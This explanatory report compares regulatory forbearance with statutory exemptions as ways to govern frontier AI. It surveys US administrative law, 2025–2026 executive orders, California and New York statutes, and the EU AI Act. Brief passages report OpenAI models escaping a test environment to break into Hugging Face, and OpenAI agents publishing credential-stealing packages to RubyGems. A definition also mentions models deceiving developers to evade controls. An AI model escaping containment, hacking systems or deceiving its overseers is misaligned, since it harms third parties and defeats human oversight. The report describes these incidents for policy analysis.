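# Regulatory Forbearance or Statutory Exemption as a Basis for Governing Frontier AI

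## What are forbearance, safe harbors, guidance and statutory exemptions?

Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's decision not to apply or enforce a legal duty that still exists. A statutory exemption is a provision in a statute that removes a person, product or activity from a duty. Either one lets a company skip something the law would otherwise require, and the two can look much alike at first, but they differ in who made the decision and therefore in who can reverse it.

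The choice between them matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Only a few companies, the frontier developers, train such models. A government that wants to place duties on them, such as testing before release, must also settle who is excused from those duties and who decides. It can write broad duties and let a regulator decide when to enforce them, or it can set the boundary in the statute, for example with a compute threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a duty applies. California and the European Union have both passed AI legislation with such thresholds. American law on banks, drugs, telephones and pollution has used both methods for decades, usually together, and the resulting instruments have confusing names.

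### How a legal duty comes into being

In US federal law, a duty begins with Congress. Both chambers pass a bill, which becomes a statute if the president signs it or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. The statute may spell out the duty in full, or it may set a goal and authorize an agency to work out the details. The agency does this by issuing an agency rule (also called a regulation), which binds companies much as a statute does.

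The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the usual steps for making a rule, known as notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, takes public comments, and then publishes the final text with its reasons. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), a study of how American law lifts duties, describes further requirements. The final text must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so an agency that wants to add a new duty partway through has to open another round of comments. A rule likely to cost the economy $100 million or more a year also needs a written analysis of costs and benefits, which a White House office reviews before the proposal and again before the final rule. An agency with good cause can skip the comments, and one count cited in the study found that agencies issued about half of all rules between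 1995 and 2012 without them.

Lifting a duty takes less procedure than imposing one. An agency can usually drop part of a proposed duty without asking for comments again, because readers should have foreseen that it might do less than it proposed. A new rule normally cannot take effect for thirty days, but a rule that grants an exemption can take effect immediately. Former staff of the White House office told Coglianese and colleagues that only costs count toward the $100 million threshold for review, so an amendment that saves industry the same sum does not get comparable review. The 1946 act prescribes almost no procedure for a simple decision to leave one company alone.

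### The ways a company escapes a duty

*Unrules* defines an unrule as any decision that lifts or limits a duty, and divides unrules into carveouts and dispensations. A carveout covers a whole category and is normally written into the same text that imposes the duty. A dispensation is granted later to a particular person or company, and the duty stays in force for everyone else.

The simplest form of regulatory relief is case-by-case nonenforcement, in which an agency knows of or expects a violation and does nothing. The agency needs no special permission from Congress, because the Supreme Court treats choosing whom to pursue as part of an agency's ordinary discretion, like a prosecutor's. The company may never receive anything in writing. A nonenforcement policy is forbearance that the agency announces in advance for a whole class of cases. It works like an exemption, although the underlying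 legal duty stays the same.

A no-action letter sits between the two. A company describes a plan, and agency staff write back that they will not recommend enforcement against it. These letters can promise little, as the rules of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, show most clearly. *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters* sets out the effect of CFTC letters and is available in the eCFR, the government's electronic edition of federal regulations. A CFTC no-action letter binds only the division that issued it, not the Commission or the staff of other divisions, and only the beneficiary may rely on it. Staff can also write exemptive letters, which do bind the Commission, but only where the Commission has a power to exempt and has delegated it to them. Interpretative letters, which give advice on what the law means, also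 bind only the issuing division, but people other than the beneficiary may rely on them.

CFTC staff will not answer anonymous or hypothetical requests, and they rarely grant relief for something a company has already done. The company must certify its facts and report any material change in them. Silence from the staff does not count as approval. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, is a little less strict about who benefits. According to the SEC's *No Action Letters*, a short explanation for investors, its staff sometimes let other parties rely on a letter sent to someone else. Agencies like the format because it takes few resources. Bloomberg Law's *SEC, CFTC Come Under Fire for Letters Blessing Company Actions* reported that when a dispute over such letters reached a federal appeals court, the CFTC argued that allowing lawsuits over them would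 discourage agencies from writing any.

Guidance is a published statement of how an agency interprets the law or plans to enforce it. It does not have the force of law, and agencies issue it without notice and comment. Most complaints about guidance concern agencies that use it to pressure companies to take on duties that no rule imposes, but it can also benefit companies when an agency publishes a narrow reading of a duty and they act on it.

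A waiver protects the company more securely, because the agency has legal authority to set the duty aside for it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes waivers from exemptions in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017). It uses "waiver" when Congress has expressly permitted the agency to grant relief and "exemption" when that permission is implied. Many agencies use the words interchangeably. In either usage, an exemption granted by an agency differs from a statutory exemption, which Congress writes itself.

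Some waiver powers are very broad. The health secretary may waive "any provision" of the subchapter that governs certain opioid-treatment projects, as far as the program requires. Others are conditional, such as the transportation secretary's power to exempt a person or class from certain motor-carrier rules, which requires a finding that safety would likely be at least as good as with full compliance. An agency has statutory forbearance authority when the legislature empowers it to set aside a legal duty and states the criteria for doing so. A well-known example is the Federal Communications Commission's authority, which covers provisions of the communications statute as well as the agency's own rules. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised program in which firms test products while some rules are relaxed for a limited time.

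A safe harbor protects anyone who meets its stated conditions from liability. Under US copyright law, for example, a website that hosts other people's uploads does not owe damages for infringing material its users posted if it removes the material on notice and meets some further conditions. Statutes, agency rules and guidance can all contain safe harbors, and the protection has no more legal force than the document that contains it.

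A statutory exemption may be express, like the 2005 provision that took hydraulic fracturing largely outside the Safe Drinking Water Act. It may also be implicit in a statutory category, a class defined in an act that determines who has a duty. The Affordable Care Act requires businesses with fifty or more full-time employees to provide health insurance, so a firm with forty-nine has no such duty, though the act contains no clause exempting it.

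| Instrument | Who makes it | How quickly | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case nonenforcement | Enforcement staff | At once, often silently | Nobody | Staff open a case |
| Nonenforcement policy | Agency head or enforcement office | Days to months | Nobody in strict law, though the agency usually keeps to it | The agency withdraws it |
| No-action letter | Agency staff, on request | Weeks to months | At most the office that signed it | Staff withdraw it, or the facts change |
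| Guidance | Agency or its staff | Weeks to months | Neither companies nor courts | The agency publishes a new view |
| Waiver | Agency with legal power to grant one | Weeks to months, longer if comments come first | The agency, toward the recipient, on stated terms | Expiry, breach of the terms or revocation |
| Decision under statutory forbearance authority | The agency Congress names | Months to more than a year | The agency, and courts if it met the criteria | New agency decision, court ruling or new statute |
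| Regulatory sandbox | Agency, sometimes under a statute | Months to set up | The agency and the participants | The time limit runs out |
| Exemption in an agency rule | Agency, after notice and comment | Often a year or more | Agency, companies and courts, if the statute allows it | New rulemaking, court ruling or new statute |
| Safe harbor | Legislature or agency | As fast as the text that holds it | As far as that text binds | The same way as that text |
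| Statutory exemption | Legislature | Months to many years | Everyone, courts included | New statute, or a ruling that it is unconstitutional |

The times are typical ones, and an urgent Congress can outrun a slow agency.

### How often federal law lifts a duty

Coglianese and colleagues counted words in federal law to test whether these instruments are rare exceptions. They adapted a method from the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University that measures the growth of regulation by counting five terms that impose duties: "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required". They added five terms that lift duties, along with their grammatical variants: "waive", "exclude", "except", "exempt" and "variance". Software then counted both sets across the main sources of federal law. As a check, two coders with legal training read 150 of the words in context and found that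 95% functioned as the researchers expected.

The software found 241,225 lifting words and 1,429,897 imposing words in the 2017 Code of Federal Regulations, which gathers agency rules in force, a ratio of one to 5.9. The ratio was one to 5.1 in the 2016 Federal Register and one to 6.0 across 1,210 of the costliest rules since 1982. It was one to 6.5 in the United States Code, the collected statutes of Congress, so statutes contain nearly as much lifting language, relative to the duties they impose, as agency rules do. The ratio in the regulations barely changed between 2005 and 2017, because both kinds of language grew by about a fifth. Tax regulations have the most lifting words, about one for every three imposing words.

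Counting words is a rough measure because it gives the same weight to a clause that spares one fishing vessel a radio unit and to one that lets an administrator waive a whole subpart for a manufacturer. The result also depends on which words are counted. "Except" alone makes up half of the lifting words in the regulations, and the researchers considered nineteen candidates and left out "permit", "suspend" and "not apply", among others. They argue that the true share of lifting is higher than their ratio, and for forbearance that is surely right, since decisions not to enforce do not appear in any of these texts. The ratio shows that permission to escape a rule is a normal part of federal law, but not how often companies use it.

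There is little evidence on that second point because agencies often don't have to disclose the relief they grant. Agencies labelled an average of 567 Federal Register notices a year as waivers or exemptions between 1979 and 2016, about one for every six final rules, but few agencies have to publish such decisions there. In random samples of 75 statutory and 75 regulatory provisions that authorize agencies to let businesses off a duty, only 15% of the statutory provisions and 20% of the regulatory ones came with any transparency requirement. Fewer than a quarter in either sample had a list of recipients that could be found. ACUS recommends that agencies publish written explanations where they can, say how long each waiver lasts and treat similar companies alike. It also advises an agency that keeps granting the same waiver to consider changing the rule.

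### Rules and standards

Whoever writes a duty or an exemption must also choose how precise to make it. Legal scholars call a precise requirement, such as "do not drive faster than 65 miles per hour," a rule, and a less precise one, such as "do not drive at an unreasonable speed," a standard. This sense of "rule" is unrelated to agency rules. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while an official or a judge gives a standard its content afterward, for example by deciding whether 70 miles per hour in the rain was unreasonable.

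That timing determines who pays for the thinking. A rule costs more to write, since somebody must study the roads and pick the number. A standard costs more to apply, since drivers must guess at its meaning and every contested case needs a fresh judgment. Let *n* be the number of times the law comes into use. The rule is cheaper overall when

*n* × (extra cost of applying the standard) > extra cost of writing the rule.

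Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $5,000 to apply each time, and a standard costs $100,000 to write and $50,000 to apply. The rule costs $900,000 more to write but saves $45,000 per use, so the two break even at twenty uses. At ten uses the standard is cheaper, at $600,000 against $1.05 million, and at a hundred the rule is cheaper, at $1.5 million against $5.1 million. Speed limits are set as numerical rules because speeding is so frequent.

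The choice between rules and standards should depend partly on how often someone has to work out what the law requires. Frontier AI releases are few, which alone would favor standards, but a developer's lawyers and engineers may have to work out the law many times before a single release. The choice should also take into account the consequences of getting the answer wrong. A compute threshold can catch a large harmless model and miss a small dangerous one. Rules need not fit this badly, though people often assume they must. Kaplow distinguished how complex a law is from when its content is decided, and a rule with ten carefully chosen criteria can fit as closely as a standard if somebody does the work in advance and knows enough to do it.

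Statutory exemptions correspond only loosely to rules, and forbearance only loosely to standards, because Congress and agencies can each be precise or vague. Congress can exempt anything that poses "no unreasonable risk", which leaves later officials to decide what that means, and an agency can announce that it will ignore every violation below a numerical threshold.

In theory, forbearance reveals more about an agency's enforcement when the duty is precise than when it is vague. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) analyzes a state that finds enforcement costly and sometimes does without it. A driver who passes a patrol car at 80 in a 65 zone without being stopped learns that the police are not enforcing the limit. If the law instead bans unreasonable speed, the same driver cannot tell whether the police have stopped enforcing it or thought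 80 was reasonable, and may keep driving carefully.

### One testing duty and four ways around it

Suppose Congress passes a Model Testing Act that requires an outside laboratory to test any general-purpose AI model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities before its release. A Testing Bureau can make rules under the act and fine violators, and anyone harmed by an untested model can sue its developer. Arden, a fictional developer, already sells a tested model. It wants to release a modest update without paying for a second round of tests, and the government lets it. Two years later, a new president appoints a Bureau chief who thinks updates need testing too. That same month, a hospital sues Arden because the update miscalculated drug doses, a fault that a test would have caught.

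If Arden's relief was a staff letter, the new chief can have it withdrawn that afternoon. Arden could then be fined for every further release without a test. It could also be fined for past releases, since the duty existed all along and the general federal time limit for civil fines is five years, longer than a presidential term. Arden would plead that it relied on the letter, and how far a court would protect that reliance is a separate question. The letter does little to protect Arden against the hospital, because staff promised only that the Bureau would not take action. Arden might show the letter to a jury as evidence that it acted in good faith, but it still broke the act.

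If the Bureau had issued, in its own name, a nonenforcement policy for all modest updates, Arden's competitors would have relied on it too. A chief who withdrew it would have faced more protest and might have had to give a court reasons. But the duty would still have existed, and the hospital could still have sued over a breach of it.

Suppose instead that the Bureau went through notice and comment and adopted a rule defining "release" to exclude modest updates. The new chief would have to go through notice and comment again to undo it, which could easily take a year, and Arden would have no duty to test in the meantime. The repeal would normally apply only to future releases, because agencies generally need express permission from Congress to make retroactive rules. The hospital's claim under the act would also fail if the rule is valid, but Arden faces a real risk that it isn't. In 2014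 the Supreme Court struck down an Environmental Protection Agency carveout for smaller sources of greenhouse gases because the text of the Clean Air Act left no room for it. If the Testing Act covers "every release", a judge in the hospital's case might reach the same conclusion about the Bureau's definition.

If Congress had amended the act to exempt modest updates, the new chief could still dispute whether Arden's update was modest, but only another statute could restore the duty. The hospital would have no claim under the Testing Act, and no court could hold that the exemption exceeded the act, because the exemption would be part of it.

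The hospital can also sue Arden for negligence under state law, claiming that it sold a product without reasonable care. None of the four instruments blocks that claim by itself. A federal exemption from testing means that Arden had no federal duty to test, but not necessarily that skipping the test was reasonable. To block the claim, Congress would also have to enact a safe harbor from damages for developers who meet set conditions, or a clause that displaces state law, which lawyers call preemption. A safe harbor in the statute would bind the judge in the hospital's case, but the same words in a Bureau guidance document would describe only what the Bureau itself planned to do.

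## Which approach governs frontier AI today?

As of December 2026, no federal statute in the United States places duties specifically on frontier developers. President Trump's administration deals with them through executive orders, voluntary commitments and private requests, and once through an export control order that led a company to withdraw two models. California, New York and the European Union have passed statutes that define who has a duty and what it is.

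An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can steer how officials use powers Congress has given them, but it cannot on its own create a duty for a private company.

### The order on state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), concerns state governments more than AI companies. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws, and the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. That list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The disclosure criterion matters for frontier AI because the California and New York acts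 consist largely of disclosure duties.

States on the list lose eligibility for part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allows. For their other discretionary grants, agencies must also consider requiring any state with a conflicting AI law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law while it receives the money. Such an agreement would be forbearance in the strict sense, by the state.

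Trump also directed the chair of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. He directed the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices displaces state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. It is up to the courts whether agencies can displace state statutes this way.

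The order does not add or remove any duties for developers. Trump therefore also asked two advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws, except for laws on child safety, laws on states' own use of AI, and most rules on data centers. The *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, but AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as a proposal, not as law.

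### Voluntary review before release

The second order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, deals with the models themselves. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency sixty days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The process sets a level above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides which models qualify.

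The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30-day limit was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed text with a May draft that allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14.

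Developers cannot see the threshold that defines a "covered frontier model," though the term resembles a statutory category. A company can tell from its own records whether it trained a model with more than a given number of operations, but it can learn whether the model exceeds a classified benchmark only by asking the government. The benchmark does measure what a model can do, which a count of operations does not, and officials can revise it without a vote in Congress.

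Trump ruled out reading this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government. A developer can therefore decline to take part without breaking any law, and one that takes part gains nothing it could rely on in court. BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs industry self-regulation programs, noted in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) that the order does not envision a safe harbor. Even if officials examine a model for 30 days and raise no objection, the developer has no protection against a later lawsuit.

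The agencies apparently finished the framework on time, though the evidence for this is weak. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), a blog post by the consultant Alex Goryachev, reports that White House officials reviewed the final version with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. By then, officials had already intervened in the release of two companies' models without a framework in place.

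### Two companies' models held back in June

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, Anthropic received an export control directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

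The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government had learned of the technique from a report by Amazon researchers, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A senior official instead told Fox Business that Anthropic had brought the controls on itself by the way it responded to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders had little basis for judging between the two accounts, because when Just Security, a law and policy journal, examined the affair, the government had not published the order, the reason for it, or its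 legal basis.

According to Just Security, the directive's likeliest legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular activity, and the department has done so fairly regularly for chip exports to China. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog concluded that the provisions Commerce cited fitted badly. One covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the directive restricted all foreign nationals and did not specify which such uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision fits better, though Congress did not write it as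 a way to approve AI releases.

Commerce first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of government-approved organizations. On June 30, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn both models, Commerce lifted the controls on them, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

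OpenAI's case involved no known legal order. In late June, the White House asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to an unnamed source in CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told colleagues in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI, whose main rival had just lost two models overnight, complied but said publicly that such gatekeeping should not become the default. The public got a version of GPT-5.6 on July 9, about two weeks after the request.

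The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the result a "licensing system in disguise". It also dislikes formal pre-approval, but pointed out that a licensing agency such as the Food and Drug Administration must at least decide on technical grounds and through an established process. Cato complains that nobody outside government knows what made these models too dangerous to release, or what made them safe again. This is hard to dispute, since officials have published no standard. Cato also claims that companies that skip the voluntary tests will face retaliation, but there is less support for this. Anthropic says it spent the weeks before launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, among others, and the directive came anyway. That may worry a developer deciding whether to cooperate more than the threat of retaliation does.

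Companies also hold models back on their own. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed a new model because its researchers had raised security concerns (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Without a public record of official requests, outsiders can't tell a voluntary delay from one that officials requested unless someone involved discloses the reason.

### The September accord

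On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the four layers of control that it sets out for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking by the model itself;
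- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above.

The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The text leaves open turning the measures into law later. The signatories disagree about how much they have settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

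A White House task force oversees the follow-up. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027, and commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers. The report is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

On December 3 the task force and the companies set deadlines for the accord. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan and timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance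 by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. They may also have little to audit against at first, since companies are to hire them a month before the internal standards are due. The companies agreed in the accord to develop standards and best practices together.

None of this is forbearance, because the companies had no legal duty to hire auditors. The nearest thing to a penalty comes from the FTC, which enforces a general statutory ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. BBB National Programs points to cases that the agency brought against DoNotPay and Air AI over unsupported claims about their AI products. The FTC might be able to bring a similar case against a company that advertises an outside audit and then skips it. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed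 Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. If the FTC found a violation and let it go, that would be forbearance, because the agency would be declining to enforce a statute. But the statute dates from 1914, and it does not require a developer to test a model or report an incident.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and its main duties took effect on January 1, 2026. The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. That count includes later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

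The duties depend on the developer's size, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not retaliate against employees who report safety risks. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased models and govern their own internal use. They must review the framework every year and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million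 for each violation.

A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The reportable incidents are narrower than the name suggests. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, counts four kinds, in recommendations that accompany *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*:

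- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model with the same result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

An escape by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was an early test of these definitions, and Newsom has since ordered state agencies to recommend changes to them.

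SB 53 relies on statutory categories that work as exemptions. A developer with $400 million in revenue, for example, has no duty to publish a framework. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definitions of these categories by rule. Under the final act, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and recommends updates, but only the legislature can adopt them.

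Newsom had vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, with fines of up to 30% of the cost of the computing power for repeat violations. SB 53 has none of these. The voluntary federal accord therefore has a stricter audit provision than California's binding act. However, a developer that skips the accord's audit breaks a promise to the president, whereas it risks a fine if it files its California incident report late.

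New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, prohibited the release of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It required incident reports within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power, regardless of revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that weakened it and brought it closer to SB 53. The version she announced keeps the 72-hour deadline and requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. It lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act's requirements take effect on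 January 1, 2027.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more companies and imposes more duties than either state act. It applies directly in every member state, and its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2025. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The Commission alone enforces these rules and can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,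 whichever is higher.

For a year before the Commission received its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, providers had duties that no regulator could enforce with a fine. This resembled forbearance from a provider's point of view, but the EU's legislators had written the delay into the act, so the Commission could not change its length. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office.

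Two softer instruments fill in the act's general terms. Providers may sign the Code of Practice and then follow it to demonstrate compliance; OpenAI has signed. The Commission's guidelines set out how it interprets the act and on what basis it will enforce it. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission, which holds all the enforcement power, has indicated that it will focus on monitoring whether signatories keep to the code, and that they can count on "increased trust". This mild promise gives signatories less than a safe harbor would, because no provision of the act shields them if the Commission changes its mind.

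The best-known report under these rules followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, though it may not have had to under a literal reading of the act. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, legislators defined "serious incident" for AI systems before they added the rules on models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" there seems to mean physical objects, and the break-in damaged none.

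The Commission's guidelines had partly addressed this problem by treating serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the code contains similar wording. The Institute finds this reading persuasive because the duty exists to keep regulators informed, but a court could still reject it. The act also may not cover models that a company uses only internally, since nobody has placed them on the EU market. An unreleased OpenAI model was mainly responsible for the break-in, but the Institute argues that the incident fell under the act because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released while the incident was under way, also took part.

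To encourage reporting, the Institute suggests that the AI Office could promise to treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to monitor rather than punish them. Such a promise would be a nonenforcement policy in the strict sense.

### Discretion with no AI statute behind it

| Measure | Instrument | Who has a legal duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of December 2025 | Presidential instruction | Federal officials | None for developers |
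| Order of June 2026 | Voluntary review | Federal officials | None for developers |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | License requirement under export control law | Anthropic, until June 30 | Those of export control law |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | Informal request | Nobody | None |
| Accord of September 2026 | Voluntary commitment | Nobody | None |
| FTC subpoenas | Investigation under general consumer law | Companies that receive one | Court orders if they refuse |
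| SB 53 | Statutory categories | Frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as amended | Statutory categories | Large developers, from 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| AI Act's model rules | Statutory categories, with guidance | Providers of general-purpose models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code linked to a statute | Nobody, beyond the act itself | None of its own |

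Most federal entries in the table rest on discretion, but the federal approach as a whole is not forbearance, because forbearance requires an existing legal duty that the government sets aside. When the Commission is lenient with a signatory of the code, the signatory's duties remain in the AI Act, and a stricter Commission could enforce them. If a future president lost interest in the accord, there would be no federal testing or audit duty to enforce. Some general statutes would still apply, such as the FTC Act, export control law and the criminal laws against hacking, but Congress wrote none of them with frontier models in mind.

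The lack of a statute also affects a government that wants to be stricter. In June 2026 the administration wanted to hold back two companies' models but had no law made for the purpose, so it used export controls against one company and made a request to the other. A statute with a forbearance power would have listed the grounds for holding a model back and the findings needed to allow its release. Without such a statute, Anthropic could not show that it had met the standard for release, and the public could not check whether Commerce had applied a standard.

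Anthropic and the Cato Institute largely disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but both responded to the June episode by asking for legislation. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Cato wants Congress to limit the executive's power to significant risks and subject that power to oversight. Bills are pending, but as of late September Trump still opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus was "elusive".

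## How long does a promise not to enforce last?

A promise not to enforce a law generally lasts only as long as the officials in charge want it to, which is often less time than the government has to bring a case. The government usually has five years to seek civil fines, and the same limit covers most federal crimes, so one administration can pursue a company for conduct that the previous one allowed. Congress can make a similar promise last longer. Cannabis is the closest there is to a controlled comparison between the two kinds of promise, because the Justice Department and Congress both restrained federal prosecutors from pursuing many of the same businesses.

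### Two restraints on marijuana prosecutions

Growing, selling and possessing marijuana are federal crimes under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. Legal scholar Zachary Price's *Reliance on Nonenforcement* (2017) traces the Justice Department's restraint to a 2009 memo that told prosecutors not to focus on people who clearly complied with state medical marijuana laws. Deputy Attorney General James Cole issued the broadest version in August 2013, after Colorado and Washington had legalized recreational use. He listed the federal enforcement priorities and indicated that other cases would not be a priority as long as the state regulated the trade effectively. In 2014 he applied the same priorities to money laundering and related financial crimes.

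Cole reserved the department's power to prosecute, and Good Morning America quoted his statement that "nothing herein precludes investigation or prosecution" where a case served an important federal interest. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the memo on January 4, 2018, along with guidance dating back to 2009, according to Vanderbilt University's *Jeff Sessions Rescinds Obama-Era Enforcement Guidance* (2018). The memo had lasted four years and four months, and Sessions could end it without public comments or a vote. A senior official did not answer reporters' repeated questions about whether more prosecutions would follow.

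Congress had meanwhile imposed its own restraint through a rider, a side provision, which it attached to the act that funded the government in December 2014. The rider barred the Justice Department from spending money to prevent listed states from implementing their medical marijuana laws. It was narrower than Cole's memo because it left out recreational sales, and it expired with each year's funding unless Congress renewed it. Congress renewed it repeatedly, and it remained in effect longer than the memo.

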